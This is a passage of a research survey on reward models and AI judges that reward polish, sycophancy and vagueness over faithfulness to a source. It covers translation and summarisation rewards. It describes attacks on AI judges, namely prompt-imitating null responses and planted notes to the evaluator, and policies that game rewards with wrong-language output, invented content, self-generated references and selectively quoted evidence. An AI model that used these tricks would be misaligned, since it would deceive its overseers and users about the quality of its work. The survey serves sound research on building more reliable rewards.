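In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The researchers then compared the human majority with the choices of four reward models and three prompted judges.

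The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and the reward models disagreed more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. The prompted judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Although the models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time, the reward models disagreed with people in only about 15% of cases, because people liked the lists too.

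To see where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response had list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this tendency would always score a list 0.64 points higher than an otherwise equal response without one. The same thing happens in the noticing model at $d = 0.2$, where an output that wins 60% of the human comparisons always gets the higher reward.

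The preference for vagueness is the most worrying of the five for input-dependent tasks. A vague report such as "The backup ran and your files are in good hands" contains almost nothing a rater could compare with the tool result. But most questions in this study had no source, so the study does not show that the models would choose vague text over an accurate account of a source they could see.

In 2024, researchers ran an extreme test of whether polish alone can win by submitting the same text in reply to every request. This null-response attack targeted AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Plain persuasive text with no information about the task won under 1% of comparisons. To win, the attackers needed a structured text that imitated the layout of the judge's own prompt and confused the judge about what it was comparing. The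 attack exposed a serious security hole, but the failure of the persuasive text is evidence that the judge could detect when an answer had nothing to do with the question.

Current judges vary in how well they resist such manipulation. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ended the wrong answer in each pair with a note to the evaluator. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts from four judges built on recent Claude and GPT models, and 17% to 49% of those from nine "decision models", which are fast models that return a probability for each option without writing anything.

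Polish still affects judgments when both answers are on topic. RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, includes hard pairs in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences in the usual way. It ranked 91.3% of the easy pairs correctly but only 41.3% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 49.8% on the hard pairs. Stronger judges show the same weakness to a lesser degree. Subramanian found that GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 11.3 points lower when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

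Some evidence suggests that model judges value roughly what people value. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) ranked factors such as length, fluency and hallucination by how well they predicted a preference. When models compared existing responses, the best model's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.822. When models had to write responses deserving scores from 1 to 5, the best correlation was 0.289, largely because they treated longer responses as better. But a model judge that agrees closely with hurried people may miss the same errors they do.

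### Judges that can see the source

*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduces ContextualJudgeBench, which tests judges on answers that must rest on a supplied text. The benchmark has 2,000 pairs of responses and ranks its criteria in a fixed order. The first criterion is that a response should refuse if the text doesn't contain the answer and give an answer if it does. Faithfulness, completeness and conciseness follow, in that order. Each judge sees every pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and gets credit only if it chooses correctly both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

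The best judge, OpenAI's o1, averaged 55.3%. This average understates how well o1 checked sources, because it includes very low conciseness scores, such as 15.3% on question answering. The columns below measure faithfulness more directly. MiniCheck-7B is a checker rather than a general judge.

| Judge | Faithfulness, questions | Faithfulness, summaries | Text contains the answer | Text lacks the answer |
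|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o1 | 84.4% | 59.2% | 96.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0% | 50.4% | 92.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 50.8% | 64.0% | 52.0% |
| SFRJudge-70B | 60.8% | 54.8% | 87.6% | 32.4% |
| Skywork-70B | 48.0% | 47.6% | 82.4% | 11.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2% | 70.4% | 93.6% | 20.4% |

In the last two columns, each pair contains a refusal and a substantive answer, and the supplied text determines which is right. A judge that always chose the substantive answer would score 100% in one column and 0% in the other. Skywork-70B came fairly close to this, and even o1 did much better when the substantive answer was right. A bias towards confident, informative text would produce this pattern. The two columns use different questions, so they only approximate the earlier test of whether a preference flips with the source.

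Length does not explain the faithfulness scores, because the faithful and unfaithful responses were about equally long. The judges often changed their verdict when the order of the responses changed. Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the explanations of six judges to check whether their verdicts rested on the right criterion. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average when only correct verdicts that met this test were counted, though it fell less for verdicts on faithfulness and refusals. Most judges also became less accurate as the supplied text grew longer.

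In *RAG-RewardBench*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested 45 reward models on answers drawn from retrieved documents. The best model scored 78.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing. It scored 85.9% on general helpfulness but only 68.1% on citations, where it had to notice missing, excessive or wrong references to the documents. Four commercial models supplied the benchmark's labels, and Jin and colleagues discarded responses on which those models disagreed. This may have removed the hardest cases, which would make the scores too high.

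Smaller open models still do poorly without special training. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, tested 14 such models, with up to 27 billion parameters, as reward models on ContextualJudgeBench. On single comparisons, most did only marginally better than the 50% expected from guessing. This was partly because the scoring method added up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, which tended to favour short responses.

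Franzone and colleagues then trained several models with DPO on pairs in which the preferred response was the one better grounded in the supplied text. The models improved, most of all at refusing to answer when the text lacked the answer. On a new benchmark of legal questions, the best mix of training data raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points, provided that the researchers balanced response lengths. The models had evidently been capable of using the source better than they did after their ordinary training.

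Frontier judges have improved a great deal since o1. Subramanian's tests included JudgeBench, where the judge has to work out which answer is correct, but did not focus on faithfulness to a source. GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% without reasoning and 93.1% with it, and Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7%. The gain from reasoning suggests that AI judges also need extra computation to check answers. A 4-billion-parameter model improved from 65.6% to 84.0% when it could reason first, but took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop, compared with 0.7 seconds for a decision model of the same size. A developer who needs thousands of judgments for each training step therefore has a strong incentive to skip the reasoning, like a crowdworker tempted to skip the article when paid 30 pence a pair.

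### Can better labelling fix the reward?

Better labels could in principle remove most of the harm, since training on actual correctness did so in the control experiment by Wen and colleagues. It is less clear how close clearer instructions, expert raters, more time or better tools would bring labels to that quality.

Instructions have some effect on what raters reward. When Hosking and colleagues had crowdworkers look for specific errors before giving an overall score, the scores tracked those errors more closely. The workers may only have made their scores consistent with the errors they had just marked, rather than noticing more errors. The added step also doubled the price from 30 to 60 pence per pair. Xu and colleagues found that giving AI judges the exact criterion that separated two responses brought only small gains on average.

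Expert raters make a larger difference. In outputs written in the models' default style, Hosking and colleagues found inconsistency about three times as often as the crowdworkers did, and factual errors almost five times as often. They were checking their own study, so motivation, and probably extra time, may explain part of the gap. Expert labels are also expensive, and a few may not be enough. In the noticing model, if experts notice 90% of errors and ordinary raters notice 20%, experts would have to label 29% of the pairs just to make the two outputs score equally.

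Adding more raters of the same kind helps less. Hosking and colleagues suggest carefully aggregating several annotators' judgments as a partial fix, but a majority vote helps only if each rater is more likely than not to choose the correct output. Xu and colleagues found that juries of three AI judges rarely did better than their strongest member.

Untimed ratings did not by themselves produce a reward that was safe to optimise in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The reward trained on untimed ratings of arguments raised the false-positive rate by 24.1 points, about as much as the Chatbot Arena reward did. More time clearly can help, since the correct answers to the experiment's passage questions came from groups of three to five people without a time limit. They did not test whether evaluators with unlimited time would have caught the errors in the trained policy's answers, though some surely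 would have.

Researchers can also keep the labels and correct the training. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was rejected, which cut disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Liu and colleagues changed only the surface of each chosen response, such as its formatting or tone, and gave less weight to pairs whose reward gap shifted a lot as a result. Accuracy on the hard RM-Bench pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for the smaller model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for the larger one. These methods reduce the effect of polish on the reward, but they cannot supply information that the raters never looked up. If every rater missed the 37 failed files, even a reward model that ignores polish would not learn from their labels to prefer the report that mentions them.

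Highlighting the relevant part of the source is a direct way to try to make checking easier, but none of these human studies tested it. Subramanian measured something similar for AI judges by giving them a short reference answer, which GPT-5.6 wrote once for each prompt. With it, 11 of the 14 decision models scored between 90.3% and 93.4% on JudgeBench, close to the judges that could reason. When picking the best of 16 responses, one decision model with a reference answer was right 90.8% of the time at half a cent per prompt, while GPT-5.6 with reasoning was right 91.2% of the time at about eight cents.

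A reference answer helps a judge check only what the reference contains. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of qualities, adding one lowered the strongest decision model's score from 87.0% to 81.8%, probably because the judge was told to check only whether the final answers agreed. A reference containing "backup completed, 412 GB saved" would lead a judge to approve the polished report. For the same reason, it matters who highlights the passage. Wen and colleagues' policies learned to quote it selectively in support of wrong answers, so a rater who checks only the lines the policy highlights may be easier to fool than one who searches the source independently.

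## Translation rewards and the neglected source text

A translation can read well and still leave out something the original says. In an example from *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026), an English news sentence reports that a new tax will make train passengers pay a bit more "to travel AC and first class". The Malayalam translation mentions the tax and the slightly higher fares but drops the restriction to air-conditioned and first class, so a passenger with an ordinary ticket would expect to pay more too. A reader could not detect the omission from the Malayalam alone, but all three annotators who compared it with the English noted that something was missing.

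Translation researchers have long treated accuracy and fluency as separate qualities. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) recount in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that evaluators in the 1960s rated "fidelity" and "intelligibility", and later ones rated "adequacy" and "fluency". The distinction partly fell out of favour because it lacked agreed formal definitions, and because systems optimised for closeness to a human translation became fluent anyway. Most current metrics return one number, and developers now use several of these metrics as rewards.

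### What each scorer receives

Every scorer receives the translation, but they differ in what else they receive.

| Scorer | Source | Human reference translation |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF, BLEURT | No | Yes |
| COMET; MetricX and xCOMET with a reference | Yes | Yes |
| COMET-QE, CometKiwi; MetricX and xCOMET without a reference | Yes | No |
| Generative judge | Yes | Optional |
| Probability under a language model | No | No |

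BLEU and chrF count the sequences of words or characters that a translation shares with the reference. They can penalise lost content without using the source, because a good reference contains that content. A translation that omits "first class" will usually share less with a reference that includes it. The probability that a language model of the target language assigns to a translation measures only generic quality.

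The quality estimation models in the third row usually learn from human ratings. Sindhujan and colleagues point out that such a rating is often a single number from 0 to 100, with no record of what lowered it. A model therefore has to learn from many examples whether ratings fall because of lost details or clumsy grammar. These models are attractive as rewards because developers can train a policy with them using only untranslated text, which matters most for languages with few existing translations. A generative judge can work from the same inputs.

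### Do quality estimation models use the source?

A model that receives the source text may not use it. After models built on pre-trained multilingual language models dominated a 2019 competition in quality estimation, Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) examined this problem in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* They found that models could do well on the standard datasets with only the source or only the translation. The datasets were also skewed towards good translations and contained statistical artifacts that correlated with the human labels.

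A model that sees only the source or only the translation can't check whether the two match. It can still learn that complicated sources tend to get worse translations and that clumsy translations tend to get low ratings. Sun and colleagues concluded that quality estimation models might capture the fluency of the translation and the complexity of the source, but not accuracy.

Their test is better evidence about the datasets than about any one model. A model that does well on partial input may still use the rest when it has it, and the same is true of the maths reward models tested without the question.

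Current models have improved, and some evidence suggests they track how well a translation preserves the source's content. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, used a translation model to translate passages from novels into English and then back into the original language. CometKiwi's scores for the English correlated strongly with the similarity between the original passage and its round-trip version. However, the shortcut that Sun and colleagues identified could produce part of this correlation, because simple passages are likely both to change little in the round trip and to get high scores.

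Comparing several translations of the same source removes that shortcut. *GRRM* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this to study reward models for translation. On five sets of translations with human ratings, CometKiwi-XXL ranked 58% to 67% of pairs correctly, compared with 36% to 44% for random guessing. It did much worse on a challenge set of Chinese and English texts full of idioms, slang and technical terms, where it had to prefer an expert human translation to the best of four outputs from a weaker model. It did so 46.7% of the time, compared with 44.7% for random guessing.

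This contrast would be expected from a model that recognises fluent writing and obvious mismatches but misses a plausible misreading of an idiom. It doesn't prove that the model neglects the source, because a model could compare the source and translation carefully and still not know the idiom. None of these three tests checks whether a preference flips when one detail of the source changes.

### How rare errors take over during training

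An occasional wrong score does little harm when researchers average over thousands of translations to compare systems. During training, however, the policy can learn to produce translations that trigger the same scoring errors repeatedly. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) documented this with older models in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*. They trained a policy with repeated rounds of rejection sampling, using a quality estimation model to pick the best of eight translations of each source.

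In one example, the correct English translation of a Chinese heading is "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:". The quality estimation model COMET-QE-DA scored this translation 2.84. It scored a German translation of the same heading 4.58, although the task was to translate into English. The highest score, 5.60, went to an output that gave the correct heading and then added a list of advice that was not in the Chinese, including "Always drink responsibly" and "Never drink alone".

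Such an error can spread quickly. Suppose a policy makes it 1% of the time and the quality estimation model always scores it highest. If the policy makes eight attempts per source and trains on the highest-scoring one, the error appears in 7.7% of the new training data. If the policy then reproduces the error at that rate, the share rises to 47% in the next round and 99% in the one after. Real policies learn more gradually, but He and colleagues did see error rates stay low through the early and middle phases of training and then surge.

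The remedy was to give a translation a reward of minus infinity if it was in the wrong language or its length relative to the source fell outside an acceptable range, so that it could never be picked for training. The effect of these penalties depended on the setting. With COMET-QE-DA as the reward and a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model on language pairs with little data, training without penalties lowered the BLEURT score from 59.4 to 41.4, while training with them raised it to 65.9. For Llama 2 on the same language pairs, BLEURT rose by about 11 points with or without penalties.

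The first model's results also show that COMET can be misleading as an evaluation metric. Its COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while its BLEURT score fell by 18 points, even though COMET could compare each output with a human reference. He and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language.

The penalties also miss any invented phrase of normal length in the right language, and He and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations remain hard to detect. Their rule would reject the whisky advice only because the list is long.

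### Training on quality estimation alone

*Mending the Holes* by Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) shows that newer quality estimation models have similar weaknesses. The paper introduces WALAR, which trains translation policies without human translations and uses MetricX as its base reward. MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. The researchers collected four kinds of bad output from training and illustrated them with an English sentence about gymnastics safety that the policy was supposed to translate into Chinese.

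- *Wrong language.* The policy produced a broadly accurate translation in Korean, which scored −2.36. MetricX received the source and the output but no statement of which language the user had asked for.
- *Non-translation.* The policy paraphrased the English sentence in English. This scored −3.08, since the meaning was almost unchanged.
- *Self-generated reference.* The policy wrote a Chinese translation and then repeated it. MetricX can work with or without a human reference, which it receives as extra text after the translation. The repeated text took the reference's place and naturally matched the translation, and the output scored −2.91.
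- *Over-translation.* The policy wrote a fluent Chinese translation but added that athletes could concentrate on training and competition without worrying about safety. This scored −2.05, the best of the four.

A 0.5-billion-parameter model produced self-generated references in every case. The two 8-billion-parameter models never did, so the main experiments don't show whether WALAR would stop this behavior.

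WALAR adds two rewards to MetricX. A language identification model checks each output, and any in the wrong language receives −25, the lowest score on the MetricX scale. This removes the gain from both the Korean translation and the English paraphrase.

The second reward covers additions and omissions. An embedding model, which represents words as vectors, pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the translation, so it falls when the policy adds material. Recall divides by the number of words in the source, so it falls when the policy leaves material out. The alignment score combines the two:

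$$r_{\text{align}} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The total reward for an output in the right language is the MetricX score plus 20 times this alignment score. Suppose a source and its translation each have ten words, nine of which pair up, so precision, recall and the alignment score are all 0.9. If the policy adds an invented five-word clause, precision drops to 0.6 and the alignment score to 0.72. This lowers the weighted alignment term by 3.6 points, more than the MetricX penalty for any of the four bad outputs.

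The table shows how each reward affected LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model. Human references averaged 62 tokens. The last two columns cover translation into seven languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU. xCOMET was computed with references here, and outputs in the wrong language received the lowest possible score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
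| Before training | 7.67% | 83 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.7 | 73.0 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.44% | 65 | 20.9 | 72.4 |

The language check nearly eliminated wrong-language output but left spBLEU below its starting point. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to over-translation, which the word alignment score then reduced. But the policy without word alignment did slightly better on xCOMET than the policy with it. If the explanation is right, xCOMET was still rewarding padded translations, even though this neural metric has access to both the source and a reference.

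The evidence for that explanation is good but incomplete. The untrained model's outputs were even longer, at 83 tokens, and had a higher spBLEU score than those of the policy trained with the language check, so length can't be the full explanation. An AI judge with access to references gave the original model an average score of 57.3 and the WALAR version 67.0, and human annotators preferred WALAR in both language pairs they examined. Both comparisons were with the original model, so they don't isolate the contribution of word alignment.

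Word alignment also lets a policy raise its score by copying words from the source, since a copied word pairs perfectly with itself. The researchers had to detect and mask copied passages before computing the score. Wrong details are harder to fix by detection and masking. If a translation changes "37 files failed" to "0 files failed", at most one word goes unaligned, and the two numbers may be similar enough in context to be paired anyway.

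### Degenerate output and unfaithful output

The 92.43% figure is striking, but it is weak evidence that translation rewards favor polish over accuracy. The Korean translation and the English paraphrase both convey what the English source says, and neither would fit a different source. The reward neglected the instruction to write in Chinese, which MetricX never received. Doubled translations are also a form of degeneration that anyone reading them would notice.

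The whisky advice and the invented clause about athletes are closer to the polished backup report, because both are fluent, sound helpful and say things the source doesn't support. A reader who knows only the target language would have no reason to object to the clause about athletes. These individual examples show that quality estimation models sometimes reward unfaithful text, but neither study reports how often a normal-length hallucination outscores a faithful translation.

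The distinction affects the choice of remedy. Language identification and length limits take little compute and work well against degenerate output. But they may make a policy look repaired while it still makes errors that can only be detected by comparing the translation with the source.

### Scoring translations one at a time or together

A generative judge can analyse the source before it gives a score, which might make it less vulnerable. Yang and colleagues found that it matters whether the judge sees one translation at a time or several together.

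A *pointwise* judge scores each translation separately. Yang and colleagues trained their policy with GRPO, so the policy learns nothing from a group of outputs that all get the maximum score. Across seven test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum score to between 28% and 64% of translations when it judged them separately, and to between 22% and 40% when it judged them together.

Their own model, GRRM, receives the source and all the candidate translations. It writes a comparison, ranks the candidates and gives scores that match the ranking. The researchers also trained a pointwise judge and a Bradley–Terry reward model as baselines. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model and were trained on Chinese–English data. The researchers then trained translation policies with each reward. The table shows the average quality of the resulting translations out of 100, as scored by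 a separate AI judge with human references.

| Reward | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT, with references | 88.2 | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 88.8 | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.9 | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Pointwise generative judge | 89.0 | 45.5 | 8.2 |
| GRRM | 89.9 | 87.9 | 83.9 |

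With the pointwise judge, the policy got better at translating into English but much worse at translating into other languages, because it tended to answer in English whatever the target language. Its rewards still rose quickly to near the maximum during training. So a judge that can write out an analysis may not check the most basic requirement of the task, that the translation is in the target language.

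GRRM avoided the collapse with training data from the same language pair. Yang and colleagues credit direct comparison, which makes an error stand out beside a better candidate, as one English answer would among three German ones. They acknowledge that if all the candidates share an error, the least bad one still receives a high relative score. If all four answers to a request for German were in English, the reward would not push the policy toward German.

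Training with CometKiwi, a quality estimation model, as the only reward didn't collapse in this experiment, and it raised the average for the European languages by almost 10 points. A quality estimation reward therefore doesn't always fail as MetricX did in the WALAR experiments. The experiments used different policies, languages and quality estimation models, and WALAR deliberately chose language directions in which its starting models were weak.

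GRRM also did well as a ranker on the challenge set of idioms and slang, choosing the expert translation 73.9% of the time. This is the study's best evidence that GRRM's rankings take meaning into account. However, an expert human always wrote the better translation and a small model wrote the other, so a general preference for expert style could have raised its score.

### Translating back to test what survived

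Another approach is back-translation, in which a second model translates the output back into the source language without access to the original. The reward is the similarity between the original and the result. If the Malayalam sentence about train fares has lost "first class", the second model has nothing to recover it from. A polished translation of the wrong content should also score badly.

Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this reward in *HOMURA*, a study of translation for subtitles and dubbing, where the text has to fit the time available. Their 8-billion-parameter policy translated Chinese speech into English, German and Spanish. DeepSeek-V3 translated each output $y$ back into Chinese, and an embedding model turned the original $x$ and the back-translation $\hat{x}$ into vectors $v_x$ and $v_{\hat{x}}$. The content reward was their cosine similarity, limited to a fixed range:

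$$R_{\text{content}} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{v_x \cdot v_{\hat{x}}}{\|v_x\|\,\|v_{\hat{x}}\|},\ \tau_{\min},\ \tau_{\max}\right)$$

A separate judge gave a score of 1 or 0 for grammar, readability and use of a single language. A third reward favored outputs that stayed within a target number of syllables. Content and fluency therefore had separate scores, which makes it easier to see what the policy is rewarded for.

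For English, 86% of the trained policy's translations met the length target, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-V3 without length instructions. About 91% kept every core event after back-translation, compared with 94% for the much longer DeepSeek-V3 translations. CometKiwi scores fell from 0.748 to 0.700. When the researchers rewarded the policy for making translations as short as possible, the share that kept every core event dropped to 81%.

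These results show that a policy can shorten translations considerably without losing most of their content. However, two of the three quality measures in the main comparison used back-translation, as the policy's training did, so they may overstate how much meaning the policy preserved. CometKiwi is more independent of that training but has the weaknesses described above.

Back-translation has several weaknesses as a reward. The model that translates the output back may repair a mistake by guessing what the speaker meant, so the reward misses an error that would confuse a reader. It may also introduce mistakes and lower the score of a good translation. An output that copies the source would come back almost unchanged, so the method needs a language check. If the reward compares sentence embeddings, it may miss a wrong number even when the back-translation reproduces it exactly, because the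 embedding of a whole sentence may barely change when "37" becomes "0".

The method can also favour stiff, literal translations because they are easy to reverse. The upper limit on the content reward helps because extra similarity adds nothing once the limit is reached, and the fluency judge should catch the worst cases.

Cui and colleagues also trained a generative judge that simulates back-translation as part of its reasoning. It gives a reward only if the translation both preserves the core information and reads well, so fluency can't make up for lost content. But the judge reads the source first, which removes the main safeguard of real back-translation, because it could fill in a detail that the translation left out. In the experiments, the policy trained with this judge kept more core events than the other version in English and German and slightly fewer in Spanish.

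A reward that depends strongly on the source can also lead a policy to write text that covers the source but reads badly. In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy for the probability that another model would judge its Thai news headline to match a Chinese source. The policy's headlines covered more of the source but became verbose, badly formatted and less fluent. A length penalty applied only to outputs more than 2.5 times as long as the median in their batch, so it couldn't stop all the outputs from growing longer together.

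The policy's output was poor immediately after reinforcement learning with the source-based reward. The researchers fixed this by fine-tuning the policy once more on 10,000 headlines with Thai translations. An AI judge preferred the final version to a model trained without the reinforcement learning stage in 72.3% of cases, so the policy had evidently learned something useful from the reward.

### Can one score capture both accuracy and naturalness?

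Flamich and colleagues argue that no metric can lead to a system that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly natural. In their example, translating the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" as "My teacher is nice" gives natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman. "My female teacher is nice" keeps that information but sounds odd. Back-translation would tend to favour the odd version, because "my teacher" alone doesn't show whether the German noun was "Lehrer" or "Lehrerin".

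Their formal argument defines naturalness for a whole system rather than for one sentence. Let $Q_y$ be the distribution of a system's outputs, pooled over all sources, and $R_y$ the distribution of ordinary text in the target language. A system is perfectly natural when the distance $D(Q_y, R_y)$ between the two is zero, in which case no critic could tell its collected translations from text originally written in that language.

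Under this definition, a system could ignore the source and return random passages of ordinary text, which would be natural but useless as translations. Such a system is the extreme case of a policy that maximises a prompt-free reward.

The best accuracy available to a system $Q$ with naturalness of at least $N$ is

$$A(N) = \max_Q \text{accuracy}(Q) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -D(Q_y, R_y) \ge N.$$

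Raising $N$ rules out some systems and adds none, so $A(N)$ can never rise with $N$. The curve could still be flat, with no trade-off, if the most accurate system's pooled distribution of text matched $R_y$ exactly. That would be an unlikely coincidence, because Flamich and colleagues insist on choosing $R_y$ without reference to any translation data. They do so because what counts as natural English shouldn't depend on whether the source was German or Japanese.

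They also prove that the curve is concave for suitable distances, so near either extreme, a small gain on one side requires a larger and larger loss on the other. The theorem doesn't establish how large the trade-off is. It may be slight between close languages such as Spanish and Catalan, and larger between German and Japanese.

A policy far below the curve can improve in both accuracy and naturalness, but near the curve a gain in one requires a loss in the other. Flamich and colleagues use this to explain why optimising for an accuracy metric such as BLEU makes translations more natural at first and less natural later. They recommend plotting systems on two axes instead of ranking them by one number. Reinforcement learning still needs a single number for each output, but a developer who starts with two scores at least has to decide explicitly how to weight them.

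Griebel and Underwood looked for the tension between faithfulness and fluency in 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels. They measured faithfulness with CometKiwi. For fluency, they trained a classifier to distinguish translated English from original English by its sequences of parts of speech, and they counted a paragraph as fluent if the classifier rated it as probably original.

The two scores were almost uncorrelated, at −0.037. Longer paragraphs tended to score lower on both, which partly hid a negative relationship. After controlling for length, the correlation was −0.083 overall and −0.078 for human translations. For TranslateGemma, a recent translation model, it was slightly positive at 0.013. The overall pattern is consistent enough to take seriously, but one score explains less than 1% of the variation in the other.

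This neither confirms nor refutes the theorem, which concerns the best possible systems and whole distributions of text, not individual paragraphs by existing translators. It does suggest that fluency, measured this way, is nearly useless as evidence of faithfulness in literary translation. However, the classifier was trained on novels published between 1800 and 1930, so it may give natural modern prose low fluency scores.

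The faithfulness score may also account for some of the negative correlation. Griebel and Underwood suggest that CometKiwi could give higher scores to translations that stay close to the wording and structure of the source. If so, training a policy on CometKiwi could make its English stiffer and more source-like, while training on general preferences makes it more polished.

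## Summaries and answers drawn from documents

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so every sentence can be faithful while the summary as a whole misses the document's main point. Researchers first applied preference training to language models at scale in summarisation, so it is the best place to check whether that training made output less faithful. The original experiment suggests that it made output more faithful. Later studies, which used automatic checkers instead of human ratings, mostly found that it made output less faithful.

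### What human feedback changed in 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fine-tuned the models on summaries written by the posters. They then collected about 65,000 human comparisons, used these to train reward models, and optimised the fine-tuned models against the rewards using PPO with a KL penalty.

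The researchers took unusual care with the labels. They trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The researchers defined a good summary as one that conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, a standard close to faithfulness.

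People preferred summaries from the smaller policy trained with human feedback to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Length explains part of the gain, because the policies learned to write longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered the preference for the human feedback policies by about 5 points, but people still chose the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time.

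Labelers also rated each summary's accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, from 1 to 7. A summary containing any statement that was not in the post, however minor, could score at most 5 for accuracy. Coverage was how well the summary included the important information, and coherence was how easy it was to read without the post. The policies trained with human feedback scored higher than the supervised ones on all three, with the largest gain in coverage. Coherence was already high for every model, and coverage correlated closely with the overall rating.

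These results are evidence that preferences reward more than polished writing, because nobody can judge coverage or accuracy properly without reading the post. The same group of labelers made the training comparisons and the accuracy ratings, so errors they tended to miss would be neither penalized in training nor caught in the evaluation. But Reddit posts are short and the labelers were well trained, so the improvement in accuracy is probably real.

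Coverage and accuracy can also conflict. In one post, a bride-to-be worried that shopping for a dress without her mother would make her cry and offend her future mother-in-law. One summary mentioned her problems with the bridal party but also reported doubts about trying on dresses, which the post never expresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. Stiennon and colleagues picked this example because it was hard, so it doesn't show how often the conflict arises.

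The reward models clearly used the post. They preferred its real title to a random title from the same forum at least 97% of the time. In 97% of cases, the larger model also preferred the original summary to a version that swapped the roles of the people involved. This resembles the test of changing one detail, since both versions are on topic. However, the researchers changed the summary rather than the post, and some swapped roles look implausible even to a reader who hasn't seen the post.

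Another probe found a preference that didn't depend on the post's content. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, and the smaller reward model preferred, about two thirds of the time, summaries with "What should I do?" added, even on a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't want advice. The larger model made this mistake about a quarter of the time.

### What over-optimization did to the summaries

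Stiennon and colleagues also trained several policies against an earlier reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, people liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted they would like them more, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

At a KL divergence of 250 from the supervised model, compared with 14 to 18 for the final policies, the summaries had nearly converged on one template. A post about a broken fridge became "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer", followed by question marks, swearing and "pls halp". Summaries of posts about a roommate's rent, a colleague who watched Netflix at work and a long job search also mentioned a compromise, though it is unlikely that all four posters had tried one.

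The researchers note that these summaries still gave the rough gist of each post. The reward kept the policy on topic but led it to add the same claims to summaries of different posts, much as a reward that depended little on the prompt would. However, the samples are obviously flawed, and they come from a policy trained far past the point where a sensible developer would stop.

### Human preferences compared with other training signals

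Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) argue in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* that people can like a summary that contains hallucinations, so training on human preferences does not guarantee faithfulness. The paper's method uses no human judgments. The model summarises each document once with beam search, which tracks several likely wordings and returns the most likely, and once with random sampling, which often picks unlikely words. DPO then trains the model to favour the beam-search summary, which is usually more faithful.

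In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) generated pairs of similarly worded summaries and scored them with two metrics that take little compute. One measures how similar the summary's sentences are to the document's, and the other estimates whether the document implies the summary. They discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs on which the metrics disagreed and trained with DPO on the rest. Since the two summaries in a pair differ little in style, the model has less chance to learn style instead of consistency.

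Both studies compared their methods with training on human preferences. The table shows AlignScore results on Reddit posts. AlignScore rates how well a document supports a summary, and 100 is the best score. The 2024 row comes from Choi and colleagues, and the 2026 rows come from Ye and colleagues.

| Model | Starting model | RLHF | DPO on human preferences | The study's own method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
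| GPT-J, 2024 | 89.2 | 83.1 | 88.1 | 91.6 |
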